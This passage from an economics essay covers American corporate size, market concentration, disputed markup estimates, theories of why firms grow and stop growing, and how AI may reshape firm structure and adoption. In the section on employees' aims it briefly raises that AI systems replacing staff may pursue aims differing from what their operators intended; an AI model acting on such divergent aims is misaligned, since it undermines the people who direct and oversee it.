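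Amazon, a current example, had revenue of about $638 billion in 2024, slightly more than Sweden's GDP. Canback's *Comparing Country and Company Size* ranks it by value added as the largest American company and 63rd among countries in 2025, just above Finland, whose economy is about half the size of Sweden's. Amazon is still very large for a private company, but unlike Finland, it cannot tax residents or conscript young men.

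In *How Dominant are Big US Corporations?*, Fix divides the sales of the 500 largest American firms by federal spending. The ratio trended upwards from 1950 to 2019, then fell in 2020 to a level last seen in 1952. Fix interprets the rise as growing corporate power over government and the fall as a sign that society can reverse it.

The ratio is weak evidence for either conclusion. The sales figures count supplies more than once and include business abroad, while federal spending leaves out much of what state and local governments spend. In 2018 Fortune's 500 companies had more than three times as much revenue as the federal government spent. If their value added was about a quarter of revenue, as at Walmart, it was about $3.4 trillion, which is less than federal spending and about half of spending by all levels of government. Much government spending consists of transfers, which aren't value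 added, so no version of this comparison is exact. The ratio fell in 2020 mostly because of emergency payments during the pandemic, and American government spending has since dropped most of the way back as a share of GDP.

In a reply to Fix, the political economists Shimshon Bichler and Jonathan Nitzan prefer to compare the profits of the 200 most valuable American companies with those of the average corporation. They put the ratio at about 1,000 in 1950 and more than 15,000 in the 2000s. This measure has the tiny-firm problem in an acute form. If the top 200 take a share s of all profits and there are N corporations, then

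ratio = (s / 200) / (1 / N) = s × N / 200

The number of corporations grew about ninefold between 1950 and 2010, which would raise the ratio ninefold even if the top 200's share of profits stayed the same. With those counts, a rise in the ratio from 1,000 to 15,000 implies that the share grew from about 32 percent to 52 percent, which is a substantial increase but far less than fifteenfold.

### The ten most valuable companies

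The largest companies make up a much larger share of the American stock market than they did in 2000. *The Impact of Ten Companies on S&P 500 Market Concentration* (Value the Markets) puts the ten largest at 41 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. *Nvidia Earnings Test the S&P 500's Top-Heavy Reality* (Liimatainen, 2025) gives just over 40 percent for November 2025. In 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, the ten largest had about 27 percent. The index covers roughly four fifths of the American stock market by value, so the ten have about a third of the whole market.

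Most of that belongs to a few technology companies. In US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026), the weights of Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) added up to just over 30 percent of the index on May 7, 2026.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect, so these figures can differ greatly from a company's part in today's economy. Cencora, a medicine wholesaler, was the tenth-largest American company by sales in 2025 but is nowhere near the ten most valuable, because it makes very little profit on each dollar of sales. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, is worth far more relative to its sales because investors expect demand for those chips to keep growing. A high valuation has real advantages, such as letting a company buy rivals with its own shares. But if investors became less hopeful about AI, the top ten's share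 of market value could fall sharply within weeks, even if the companies' sales and staff stayed the same.

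## Competition and profits within markets

Most American industries have become more concentrated since the 1980s, but it is much less clear that competition has weakened. Many narrow product markets have become less concentrated, and economists using the same company accounts disagree about whether markups rose a lot or a little. Some recent evidence suggests that large firms have gained more power over their workers than over their customers.

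### Why a large firm can lack market power

A firm has market power if it can keep its price well above its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, without losing most of its customers. A steelmaker with billions in sales may have little market power, because its buyers can get identical steel elsewhere, while the only pharmacy in a remote town may have a lot. The usual measure is the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost. If a loaf sells for $3 and one more loaf costs $2 to bake, the markup is 1.5.

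Market share affects the markup, but so does the ease with which buyers can go without the product. In a standard model where firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to make,

markup = η / (η − ω)

Here ω is the firm's market share, and η is the percentage by which the whole market's sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A firm with half the market has a markup of 1.33 if η is 2, but only 1.05 if η is 10.

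Concentration can even rise because competition has become tougher. If the internet makes it easier to compare prices, customers leave expensive sellers for cheap ones, and the cheapest sellers grow. Economists have long disagreed about why concentrated industries are profitable. In the 1950s, Joe Bain thought the reason was that barriers kept rivals out and made collusion easier. Harold Demsetz replied in 1973 that efficient firms grow large and earn more. Both explanations predict high profits in concentrated industries, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as productivity.

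### Superstar firms

The best evidence on American industries comes from the Economic Census, which surveys business establishments every five years. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used it to follow 676 industries, most of them from 1982 to 2012. Over those thirty years, the four largest firms' share of sales rose by about 14 percentage points in the average retail industry, about 6 in manufacturing, and between 4 and 5 in services and wholesale trade. The leading firms' share of jobs rose less than their share of sales, much as in the economy as a whole.

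Leading firms have also become more specialised. The largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than nine by 2012. Amazon's expansion into many industries is therefore unusual.

Autor and colleagues think that a few highly productive "superstar" firms have pulled ahead, and that their growth explains much of the decline in the share of income that goes to workers. In their model,

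labour's share of a firm's value added = α / markup

where α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more labour. Suppose α is 0.6 everywhere. An ordinary firm with a markup of 1.2 pays 50 percent of its value added to workers, and a superstar with a markup of 1.5 pays 40 percent. If each produces half of the industry's value added, workers get 45 percent overall. If the superstar grows to 80 percent of the industry, workers get 42 percent, although neither firm has changed its markup.

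The theory does not guarantee this result, because tougher competition also lowers each firm's markup, which raises labour's share. In the model, the two effects cancel out exactly if productivity follows a Pareto distribution. Labour's share falls only if the most productive firms are further ahead than that distribution implies.

In the census data, most of the fall in labour's share came from sales shifting between firms, as the superstar theory predicts. In all six sectors studied, labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. Productivity grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated, which fits Demsetz's view better than Bain's.

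The link with concentration is fairly weak, however. In manufacturing, a rise of 10 points in the top four firms' share over five years was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. But the top four's share rose by only about 1 point every five years, while payroll's share fell by 2.2 points. On these figures, rising concentration accounts for less than a tenth of the fall. The full effect of reallocation is larger, because the top four's share doesn't capture shifts among other firms.

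### National chains and local competition

National figures can be misleading when customers shop close to home. For example, two towns of equal size might each have two grocers that split the local market evenly. A national chain then opens a shop in each town and takes half of each market, leaving each local grocer with a quarter. Later, one local grocer in each town closes, and the chain's share rises to 70 percent.

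| | Grocers in each town | HHI in each town | HHI for both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chain arrives | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| After it opens | 3 | 3,750 | 3,125 |
| After a local grocer closes in each town | 2 | 5,800 | 5,350 |

When the chain opens, concentration rises nationally but falls in both towns, and shoppers have more choice. After the closures, national and local concentration are both higher than at the start. The effect of chains on local competition therefore depends heavily on how many local firms they drive out.

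*Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) found that concentration in the typical American market rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014, and that it fell fastest in the smallest areas. When Walmart opened a store, the HHI, a measure of concentration, fell by about 1,500 points in that ZIP code. Some competitors closed, but the total number of stores still rose by about three for every four that Walmart opened.

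In census data, by contrast, local sales concentration rose. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) reports that the average HHI for an industry within a county rose from 4,120 in 1992 to 4,460 in 2017, while the national figure rose from 440 to 670. *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2025) uses census records of the products each shop sells and finds that local and national retail concentration rose in parallel.

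The disagreement probably comes from the data. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues used NETS, a commercial database that often estimates a shop's sales from its number of employees, whereas the law requires businesses to report their sales to the census. They checked NETS against official figures and found a close match, but they compared the location of jobs, not sales. The census is the better guide to local sales, so the claim that local markets have generally become more competitive looks doubtful, at least for shops.

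A county only roughly approximates a market, because some people shop across county lines. The census also leaves out foreign firms' direct sales to American customers, which makes industries such as carmaking look more concentrated than they are.

### Narrow products and small firms

An industry can also be too broad a category for measuring competition. Shampoo and toothpaste may come from the same industry, but consumers can't substitute one for the other. *Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2021) measured concentration in narrow markets for consumer goods and services. The median HHI fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019. But concentration was high throughout, and 44 percent of the markets were "highly concentrated" by the American regulators' standard at the time, an HHI above 2,500. Regulators lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, below even the 2019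 median.

When Benkard and colleagues grouped the same products into broad sectors, they found that concentration had risen. Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) quotes their explanation: entering a neighbouring market has become cheaper, so efficient firms now compete in one another's main markets. If a shampoo maker starts selling toothpaste, toothpaste buyers gain an option even though the company's share of all toiletries rises.

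Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, object to the HHI itself. They argue that it gives too much weight to unequal market shares and too little to the number of firms. They convert market shares p₁, p₂ and so on into a number of "effective firms":

effective firms = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_N^q)^(1/(1−q))

When q is 0, the formula counts the firms. When q is 2, it gives the inverse of the HHI (with shares as fractions, not percentages). Ahern and colleagues prefer the value it approaches as q nears 1, which gives equal weight to the number of firms and the evenness of their shares. The ten-firm economy used earlier to illustrate the HHI has 10 effective firms when q is 0, 6.2 as q nears 1, and 4.4 when q is 2.

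They applied this to jobs in American firms with at least 20 employees. On the HHI version, the average industry fell from 47 effective firms in 1990 to about 30 by 2020, a large increase in concentration. On the balanced version, the number rose from 650 to 693, a slight decrease in concentration.

Both results can be right, because leading firms can grow while the number of small firms also grows. The balanced measure better reflects how much variety an industry offers. The HHI seems more useful for questions about power, since hundreds of small firms may do little to restrain a dominant one. Neither measures firms' ability to raise prices.

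### Estimating markups from company accounts

Outsiders can rarely observe a firm's marginal cost. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, infer the markup from the firm's spending on an input that it can adjust freely, such as materials. Let θ be the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of the input. The extra input costs 1 percent of current spending on it, so

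marginal cost = spending on the input / (θ × output)

Sales are price times output. Dividing price by marginal cost therefore gives

markup = θ × sales / spending on the input

De Loecker and colleagues use the cost of goods sold as the input. This line in company accounts mainly covers materials and production labour. They estimate θ statistically for each sector and year. A firm with sales of $150 million, a cost of goods sold of $100 million and a θ of 0.8 has a markup of 0.8 × 150/100 = 1.2.

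De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger found that the average markup of listed American companies, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median barely changed. The average rose because the highest markups got higher and firms with high markups gained a larger share of sales. Average profit after all costs, including capital and overheads, rose from about 1 percent of sales to 8 percent. In a separate study of listed companies around the world, De Loecker and Eeckhout found that the average markup rose from about 1.1 to 1.6.

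### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated markup can rise when only the mix of a firm's costs has changed. Suppose the same firm replaces $20 million of production work with software and head-office staff, which its accountants record as overhead. Its cost of goods sold falls to $80 million, and the estimated markup rises to 0.8 × 150 / 80 = 1.5, although its price and total costs have not changed.

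In 2018 the economist James Traina counted overheads as variable costs too, so that moving money from one line of the accounts to the other would not affect the measured markup. He found that the average markup was roughly flat. The results in the 2017 draft of De Loecker and Eeckhout's work also varied with the method. According to Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, the draft's main estimate rose from 18 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 67 percent, but dividing total sales by total variable costs gave a rise from 12 percent to 26 percent.

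Neither treatment of overheads is quite right, because only some overheads belong in marginal cost. Sales commissions rise with every unit sold, but the chief executive's salary doesn't. De Loecker and colleagues respond that overheads grew only from 15 to 21 percent of total costs, too little to explain the rise in markups, and that profits rose as well. That is a good answer if their profit figures are right, but the tax records that Kwon and colleagues collected show only a slight rise in profitability since the 1980s.

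Changes in technology can also distort markup estimates. When the hypothetical firm automates, production inputs may contribute less to its output. If θ falls to 0.64, the markup is 0.64 × 150 / 80 = 1.2, the same as it was originally. A researcher who keeps using 0.8 would mistake automation for market power. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, let θ vary far more across American manufacturing plants than earlier studies did and do not find the same sharp rise in markups.

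The most damaging criticism concerns missing data. In a comment on the original article, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) report that its computer code dropped 27 percent of the observations, which the article never mentions. Most of the dropped observations lacked a figure for overheads, which the main calculation doesn't use. Ford, Delta and UPS are among the companies that have not always reported this figure. When Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu restored the missing observations, the average markup rose more slowly until 2008, then rose sharply to about the same level in 2016 as in the original article.

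Almost all of that late increase came from finance, where the method works badly. Lenders' accounts include interest income in sales but usually exclude interest payments from the cost of goods sold. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, a giant American mortgage company, reached 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance, the average markup rose only from slightly under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 by 2016.

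De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few unusual pharmaceutical companies explained the difference. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got much the same result. They say the reply had excluded only the industry's low-markup observations. In a more recent survey, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude that markups have risen in the United States and worldwide, largely because sales have shifted between firms.

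Both sides find that sales have moved towards firms with high markups, but they disagree about what happened to the typical firm's markup. De Loecker and colleagues attributed about a third of the overall rise to firms raising their own markups, whereas in the fuller data, excluding finance, existing firms' markups fell on average. The rise from 1.21 to 1.61 should therefore no longer be treated as established. A smaller rise is plausible. Robert Hall's estimate, which the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2020) cites, rose from 1.12 in 1988 to 1.38 in 2015.

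### Power over workers and suppliers

A firm can also profit by paying less for what it buys. For labour, the usual measure is the markdown, the revenue one more worker would bring in divided by the wage. If an extra worker brings in $30 an hour and earns $20, the markdown is 1.5. It can stay that high only if workers have few better offers or find it hard to move.

Ren and Zhang used confidential census data on listed American companies to estimate markups and markdowns separately. They found that markups had been stable for forty years while markdowns had risen, partly because larger firms, which have higher markdowns, had gained market share. This would mean that firms gained power mainly as employers. But this is a single study of listed companies, and it depends on estimates of how productive workers are.

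The rise in markdowns is surprising because local labour markets have, on average, become less concentrated. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen found that the county-level HHI for jobs fell from 3,330 in 1992 to 3,100 in 2017. It fell because work moved from manufacturing, where one plant may dominate a county, to services, where there are more employers. If each industry had kept its 1992 share of jobs, the HHI would have risen by 9 percent instead of falling by 7 percent.

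A machinist whose skills are useful only in manufacturing may therefore have fewer possible employers than before, even though the average worker has more. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. labor market concentration, competition, and worker bargaining power* adds that the move to services took people out of unionised jobs, so workers could lose bargaining power even as the number of employers grew.

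There is less evidence on firms' power over their suppliers. The markup formula assumes that a firm can't influence the prices it pays. If a supermarket chain uses its size to force a dairy to accept less for milk, its cost of goods sold falls and its estimated markup rises, even if shoppers pay the same price. Estimated markups may therefore partly reflect power over suppliers rather than customers.

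### Possible causes

Weak antitrust enforcement is the explanation with the clearest lesson for policy. On this account, authorities allowed too many mergers and tolerated too much unfair conduct. The Roosevelt Institute's *The United States Has a Market Concentration Problem* (2018) argues that American enforcement has been weakening since the 1970s, and notes that completed mergers rose from 2,308 in 1985 to 15,361 in 2017. The merger count is weak evidence on its own, because a merger of two small software firms counts as much as a merger of two airlines.

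European authorities have been tougher on large firms than American ones, so if weak enforcement were the main cause of rising concentration, concentration should have risen much less in Europe. Autor and colleagues found similar trends in both regions and concluded that enforcement is unlikely to be the main explanation. Markups, however, may have diverged. ITIF reports an estimate by the economist Thomas Philippon that American markups have risen by 14 percent relative to European ones since 2000, which Philippon attributes largely to weaker competition in the United States. If European markups had stayed at 1.2, for example, American ones would have risen from 1.2 to about 1.37. Enforcement could therefore explain some of the gap in markups even if something else raised concentration in both regions.

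Technology is the strongest candidate for that common cause. Software and logistics systems, like automation, have high fixed costs that large firms can bear more easily. Walmart could justify spending on stock tracking that a small chain could not. This explanation fits the faster productivity growth in industries that were becoming more concentrated, the similar trends across countries and the fact that the leaders' sales grew faster than their staff. But technology can also create market power, for example when people join a social network because their friends already use it. And a firm that won its customers by being better can later use its position to keep rivals out.

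Regulation can favour large firms because compliance costs often rise less than proportionally with firm size. Licensing requirements can also keep newcomers out. However, concentration has on average risen more in industries with faster productivity growth. If these barriers were the main cause, it should have risen most in sheltered industries with slow productivity growth.

Low interest rates might raise concentration by letting market leaders invest and buy rivals more cheaply than smaller firms can. An ageing population might also raise it, because slower growth in the workforce leaves less room for new firms. Both explanations fit the decades after 1980 better than those before. American interest rates rose from the 1950s to the early 1980s, and the workforce grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, yet the largest manufacturers gained share throughout. Interest rates and demographics also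 affect the whole economy at once, so they can't easily explain why concentration rose early in manufacturing and late in retail.

Economists still disagree about whether competition has generally declined. According to a critical article in The Sling, Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu have argued that the record does not show a decline, and that competition would produce many of the troubling trends. Baker and Scott Morton reply that many studies, each with different weaknesses, point to growing market power. That argument has been weaker since problems with missing data emerged in the most famous of those studies. Weak enforcement may still have done serious harm in particular industries, and Autor and colleagues name healthcare as a possible example.

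## What makes organisations grow, what limits them, and how AI changes both

Organisations grow while coordinating people inside them takes less time and money than dealing with outsiders. They stop growing when the people at the top can no longer find out what is happening below or get their decisions carried out. AI could loosen most of these internal limits, but it also makes buying from outsiders easier and lets small firms do more. Large firms have adopted AI faster than small ones, while start-ups built around it employ fewer people than their peers. The evidence does not yet show whether AI will make organisations larger or smaller overall.

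### Why organisations grow

Fixed costs of every kind, not just those of automation, favour large organisations. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of each extra unit and q the number of units, then

average cost = c + F / q

If a program costs $100 million to write and $1 per customer to run, a firm with a million customers spends $101 on each, while a firm with 100 million spends $2. Governments save in the same way, because a tax office needs one set of software whether it serves 5 million people or 50 million.

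Network effects also favour size. A messaging service with 10 users can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with 20 users can connect 190, so each new user makes the service more useful to the rest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) adds that a head office saves on communication. Fifty branches need 1,225 links to deal directly with one another, but only 50 if each deals with head office alone.

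The British economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies employ people, instead of buying each task from someone else, because using a market has its own costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for every job. An employment contract replaces many such deals with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. A firm therefore keeps expanding as long as organising one more task internally costs less than buying it.

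Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that managers make more mistakes as they take on more, so the cost of organising each extra task rises until it equals the cost of buying. Anything that changes either cost changes how much a firm does itself. For example, a sales tax makes firms larger because it falls on purchases but not on work done inside the firm. The telephone reduced both costs, and Coase thought its effect on the size of firms would depend on which fell more. AI's effect also depends on which cost it reduces more.

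Coase's rule fits governments less well than companies, because a ministry that keeps an expensive task in-house loses no customers to a cheaper rival. It may also keep policing or tax collection in-house to retain control over them.

### Why they stop growing

Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning of whole economies, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), also applies inside a large firm. Much of the knowledge that matters concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle this morning or which customer is about to leave. The person who has this knowledge may be unable to put it into a report, and the report may be out of date when it arrives. A planner or head office has to gather the facts, whereas markets avoid part of this problem through prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and everyone who uses tin has a reason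 to use less, even if they never hear about the mine.

Even well-informed managers depend on subordinates, who have aims of their own, such as an easier day or a bigger department. The head of a large company can't see who is slacking the way the owner of a three-person workshop can. Tellusant's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* notes that large companies struggle to tie pay to merit, while smaller ones can often give employees a direct stake in the firm's success.

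*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, by the economist Oliver Williamson (1967), argued that layers of management would limit a firm's size even if everyone in it shared the same goals. Williamson drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings from one to the next. In one of them, 18 people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*).

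Let s be the number of subordinates per manager, m the number of layers below the top, and a the share of the top's intent that survives each step down. Then

people in the bottom layer = s^m

share of intent that reaches them = a^m

If each manager has seven subordinates, six layers reach 117,649 people, about the average domestic workforce of the 100 largest American companies in 1998. If each layer passes on 90 percent of what the top manager intends, 53 percent reaches the bottom, compared with 94 percent if each layer passes on 99 percent.

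A hypothetical firm shows how this limits growth. A worker who does exactly what the top wants brings in $100,000 a year and costs $60,000, including a share of the managers' pay. If each layer preserves 90 percent of that value, a firm with four layers gets $65,610 from each of its 2,401 workers and makes a profit. A fifth layer would give it 16,807 workers, but each would bring in only $59,049, less than they cost. At 99 percent per layer, the firm could have 12 layers, more than enough to employ everyone on Earth, and still make money on each worker. Something else would have to limit its growth, such as falling prices as it sold more.

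Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz disputed this limit in 1978. In their model, layers of management don't cap a firm's size if employees can't tell when their bosses are checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this result depends on unrealistic assumptions. The model also deals with slacking, whereas Williamson's problem includes honest misunderstanding, which surprise checks would not prevent.

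van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think control also decays over time, because a badly informed boss asks the wrong questions and so becomes even worse informed. In eight of ten simulated runs, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions. But they got this result only after assuming that poor instructions produce disproportionately poor answers. In an earlier version without that assumption, control varied but never collapsed.

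### What earlier technology did

Technology can push decisions up or down a hierarchy. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) give an example of each in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant capital had to decide even questions of war and peace alone, but now the foreign ministry can send instructions at once. Nurses can now look up what only a doctor used to know, so they can treat many patients without one.

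In their theory, an organisation chooses between training people to handle a problem and having them ask someone above them. Imagine a factory worker who meets a certain fault 100 times a year. Learning to fix it costs $400 a year, while asking the manager takes $5 of the manager's time each time, or $500 a year. The firm therefore trains the worker, who then decides alone. If a better phone system cuts the cost of asking to $3 each time, or $300 a year, the decision moves up to the manager. If a diagnostic program then cuts the cost of learning to $100 a year, the decision moves back down to the worker.

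Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more say over decisions such as hiring and investment in plants with software that brings data on orders, stocks and staff into one system. Production workers had more freedom in plants that used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less freedom in plants with internal data networks, which make communication easier.

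Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been keener to buy such software. To test whether this explained the findings, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading seller has its headquarters, because firms nearby were more likely to have the software. For data networks, they used differences in telecommunications costs caused by national regulation. Both tests supported the original findings.

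Retail chains show how far decisions can be centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system in the 1980s that set when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock.

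Large firms could centralise decisions without employing a growing share of the workforce. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that firms investing heavily in information technology grow much more in sales than in staff. This is consistent with the largest firms' stable share of jobs.

### How AI changes each limit

**Scattered knowledge.** Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Models can learn from transcripts, sensors and sales records what an experienced worker knows but has never written down. Head office can then store and copy that knowledge, and AI also lets it process far more information at once.

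They formalise this with a firm that has N branches, of which head office can follow K. Coordination by head office multiplies the payoff from a local manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated payoff that the manager could earn alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more value than local ownership if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Take 100 cafes with an α of 0.2. If head office can follow only 50 of them, coordination has to multiply the payoff by about 2.4. If AI lets head office follow all 100, coordination only has to multiply the payoff by about 1.2.

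Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that some decisions will stay local. Machines still have little information about very rare situations, laws may require a human to decide, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, which can take more than 20 minutes to arrive. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

Their model leaves out people's reasons for withholding what they know. A cafe manager whose knowledge goes into a central system has less to bargain with. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI makes other people's information easy to exploit, and that most of the gains will go to firms with capital and market power. But they expect people who get nothing in return to keep important information secret. Some local knowledge may therefore stay out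 of central systems.

**Layers.** AI could let each manager supervise more people, so that messages pass through fewer layers. With 49 subordinates per manager instead of seven, a message reaches 117,649 people through three layers instead of six. If each layer preserves 90 percent of the intent, 73 percent arrives instead of 53 percent. Executives could also bypass the layers and use AI to search the firm's records directly. But if every manager passes up a machine-written summary of other machine-written summaries, Bartlett's problem of distortion through retelling remains.

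Hierarchies may not flatten immediately. In the model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the number of workers per expert first falls, because AI replaces workers while the firm still needs its experts. It rises again once AI is good enough for the firm to train its remaining workers to check more of the output themselves. If AI is very capable and reliable, the two layers merge into a single layer of fully trained workers.

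**Employees' own aims.** AI makes monitoring much cheaper. A manager can read only a few of a call centre's conversations, but a model can check all of them. This brings firms closer to the conditions under which Calvo and Wellisz found no limit to firm size. Firms can also replace employees with AI systems, which don't seek promotion or shorter hours and can't go on strike. However, developers can't yet be sure that an AI system will pursue what the people instructing it intended, so a firm that replaces its staff may find that its AI systems' aims also differ from its own.

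**Coordination between copies.** When a company finds a better way to handle complaints, it has to retrain its human staff, and some will misunderstand or forget. If AI agents do the work, it can copy the improvement to all of them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents can exchange information almost instantly and keep improving as they gather data. These advantages would lower a firm's costs as it grew, which favours concentration, and cheaper coordination could help it expand into unrelated industries.

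Copies of one model, given the same instructions, should also interpret them in much the same way, which would move Williamson's 90 percent closer to 100. But they also share mistakes. If 10,000 clerks apply a new rule that makes no sense, some will probably notice, but 10,000 copies of a model may all misread it in the same way.

### Buying from outsiders

AI can also reduce the cost of using markets, the other half of Coase's comparison. According to *The Headless Firm* (2026), AI agents may make it cheaper to discover prices, negotiate and enforce agreements, so the efficient size of a firm may shrink. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI products for work such as accounting or law. Customers used to buy the complete product because combining parts from several suppliers was too much trouble, but an agent can now combine them.

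Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, show why the net effect is uncertain. A company that needs q pieces of legal work a year can pay outsiders a price p for each, or do the work itself at a fixed annual cost F plus c per piece. Doing it in-house is cheaper if

q > F / (p − c)

Suppose an in-house team has a fixed cost F of $200,000 a year and a further cost c of $100 per contract, while an outside firm charges a price p of $500 per contract. A company then needs more than 500 contracts a year to justify its own team. If AI halves both internal costs, that threshold falls to 222, and more companies bring the work inside. If AI also cuts the outside price to $200, the threshold rises to 667, and fewer companies bring the work inside.

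American legal services provide an early test. Zhang and colleagues found that 29.0 percent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2024, compared with 28.7 percent in 2019, so companies had not clearly moved legal work in-house. In 2025, demand grew faster at cheaper law firms than at the largest ones, but the largest firms' revenue still rose by 13 percent on almost the same number of billable hours. They may have lost their most price-sensitive work, which let them charge more for the rest. If so, a dominant supplier can lose work to smaller rivals and still earn more.

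Individuals also represented themselves in court more often. Excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for the earlier trend.

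Responsibility for results limits outsourcing. As *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out, an organisation may have to defend what an AI-supported process produces, no matter who carried it out. A bank that uses software from five suppliers to make lending decisions still has to explain a refusal to its regulator, so it has a reason to keep some work in-house even when outsourcing is cheaper.

### Adoption by large and small firms

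Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18 percent of American firms using AI around the start of 2026 employed 32 percent of workers.

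A firm can use AI without reorganising around it. More than half of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as sales. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) looked for evidence of deeper use in large companies' legally binding annual reports. In 2025, 11 percent had built AI deeply into their business processes, and two thirds of those were technology companies. The study found no difference in productivity between adopters and other firms.

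In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's records of business customers. American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than those that didn't. The text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for all its customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from firms that already had it. The records don't cover personal accounts or rival products, so some companies without a subscription were probably using AI too.

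### New firms and smaller teams

AI has made it easier to launch a digital product alone. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examined 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. Launches rose by 40 percent in the year after ChatGPT's release, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, launches by individuals had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams. But many of the solo products were short-lived experiments, and teams took a growing share of the top rankings.

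Founding teams at formally registered firms appear to have changed very little. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that new firms in areas highly exposed to AI started with executive teams about 0.8 percent smaller after ChatGPT's release, with the decline concentrated among small firms.

Start-ups built around AI differ more clearly from their peers. Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) compares them with other American start-ups of the same age and industry. The AI firms had 25 percent fewer employees, a share of managers about 15 percent lower, and hierarchies half a seniority level flatter, but investors valued them about as highly. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, firms that built AI into their products had roughly 10 fewer staff than comparable firms. One such company, FazeShift, handles other firms' invoicing and collections with a team of ten.

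A few AI start-ups have very high revenue per employee. DataNorth's *The rise of AI-native companies* puts it in early 2026 at about $3.3 million for Cursor, which makes programming tools and had about 300 employees, and $2.7 million for Lovable, which had 146. Amazon's is about $425,000. These figures measure revenue rather than value added, and AI start-ups may pay much of their revenue to the companies whose models they use. Cursor and Lovable are also among the most successful start-ups of their generation, so we can't infer much about the typical start-up from them.

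Tighter funding may also partly explain why teams are small. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* shows that start-ups on its platform hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, then added almost no staff on net from the start of 2023, with hiring beginning to recover in 2025. Kim and Koning's comparison partly accounts for this, because the start-ups in each group faced the same funding market.

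There is much less evidence that AI has removed layers of management from established companies. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns that reports of declining numbers of middle managers don't show that AI is the cause, since companies also cut layers when they restructure or when the economy weakens. The data on start-ups don't resolve this either, because a new firm can leave out a layer of managers without dismissing anyone.

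### Catching up and innovating

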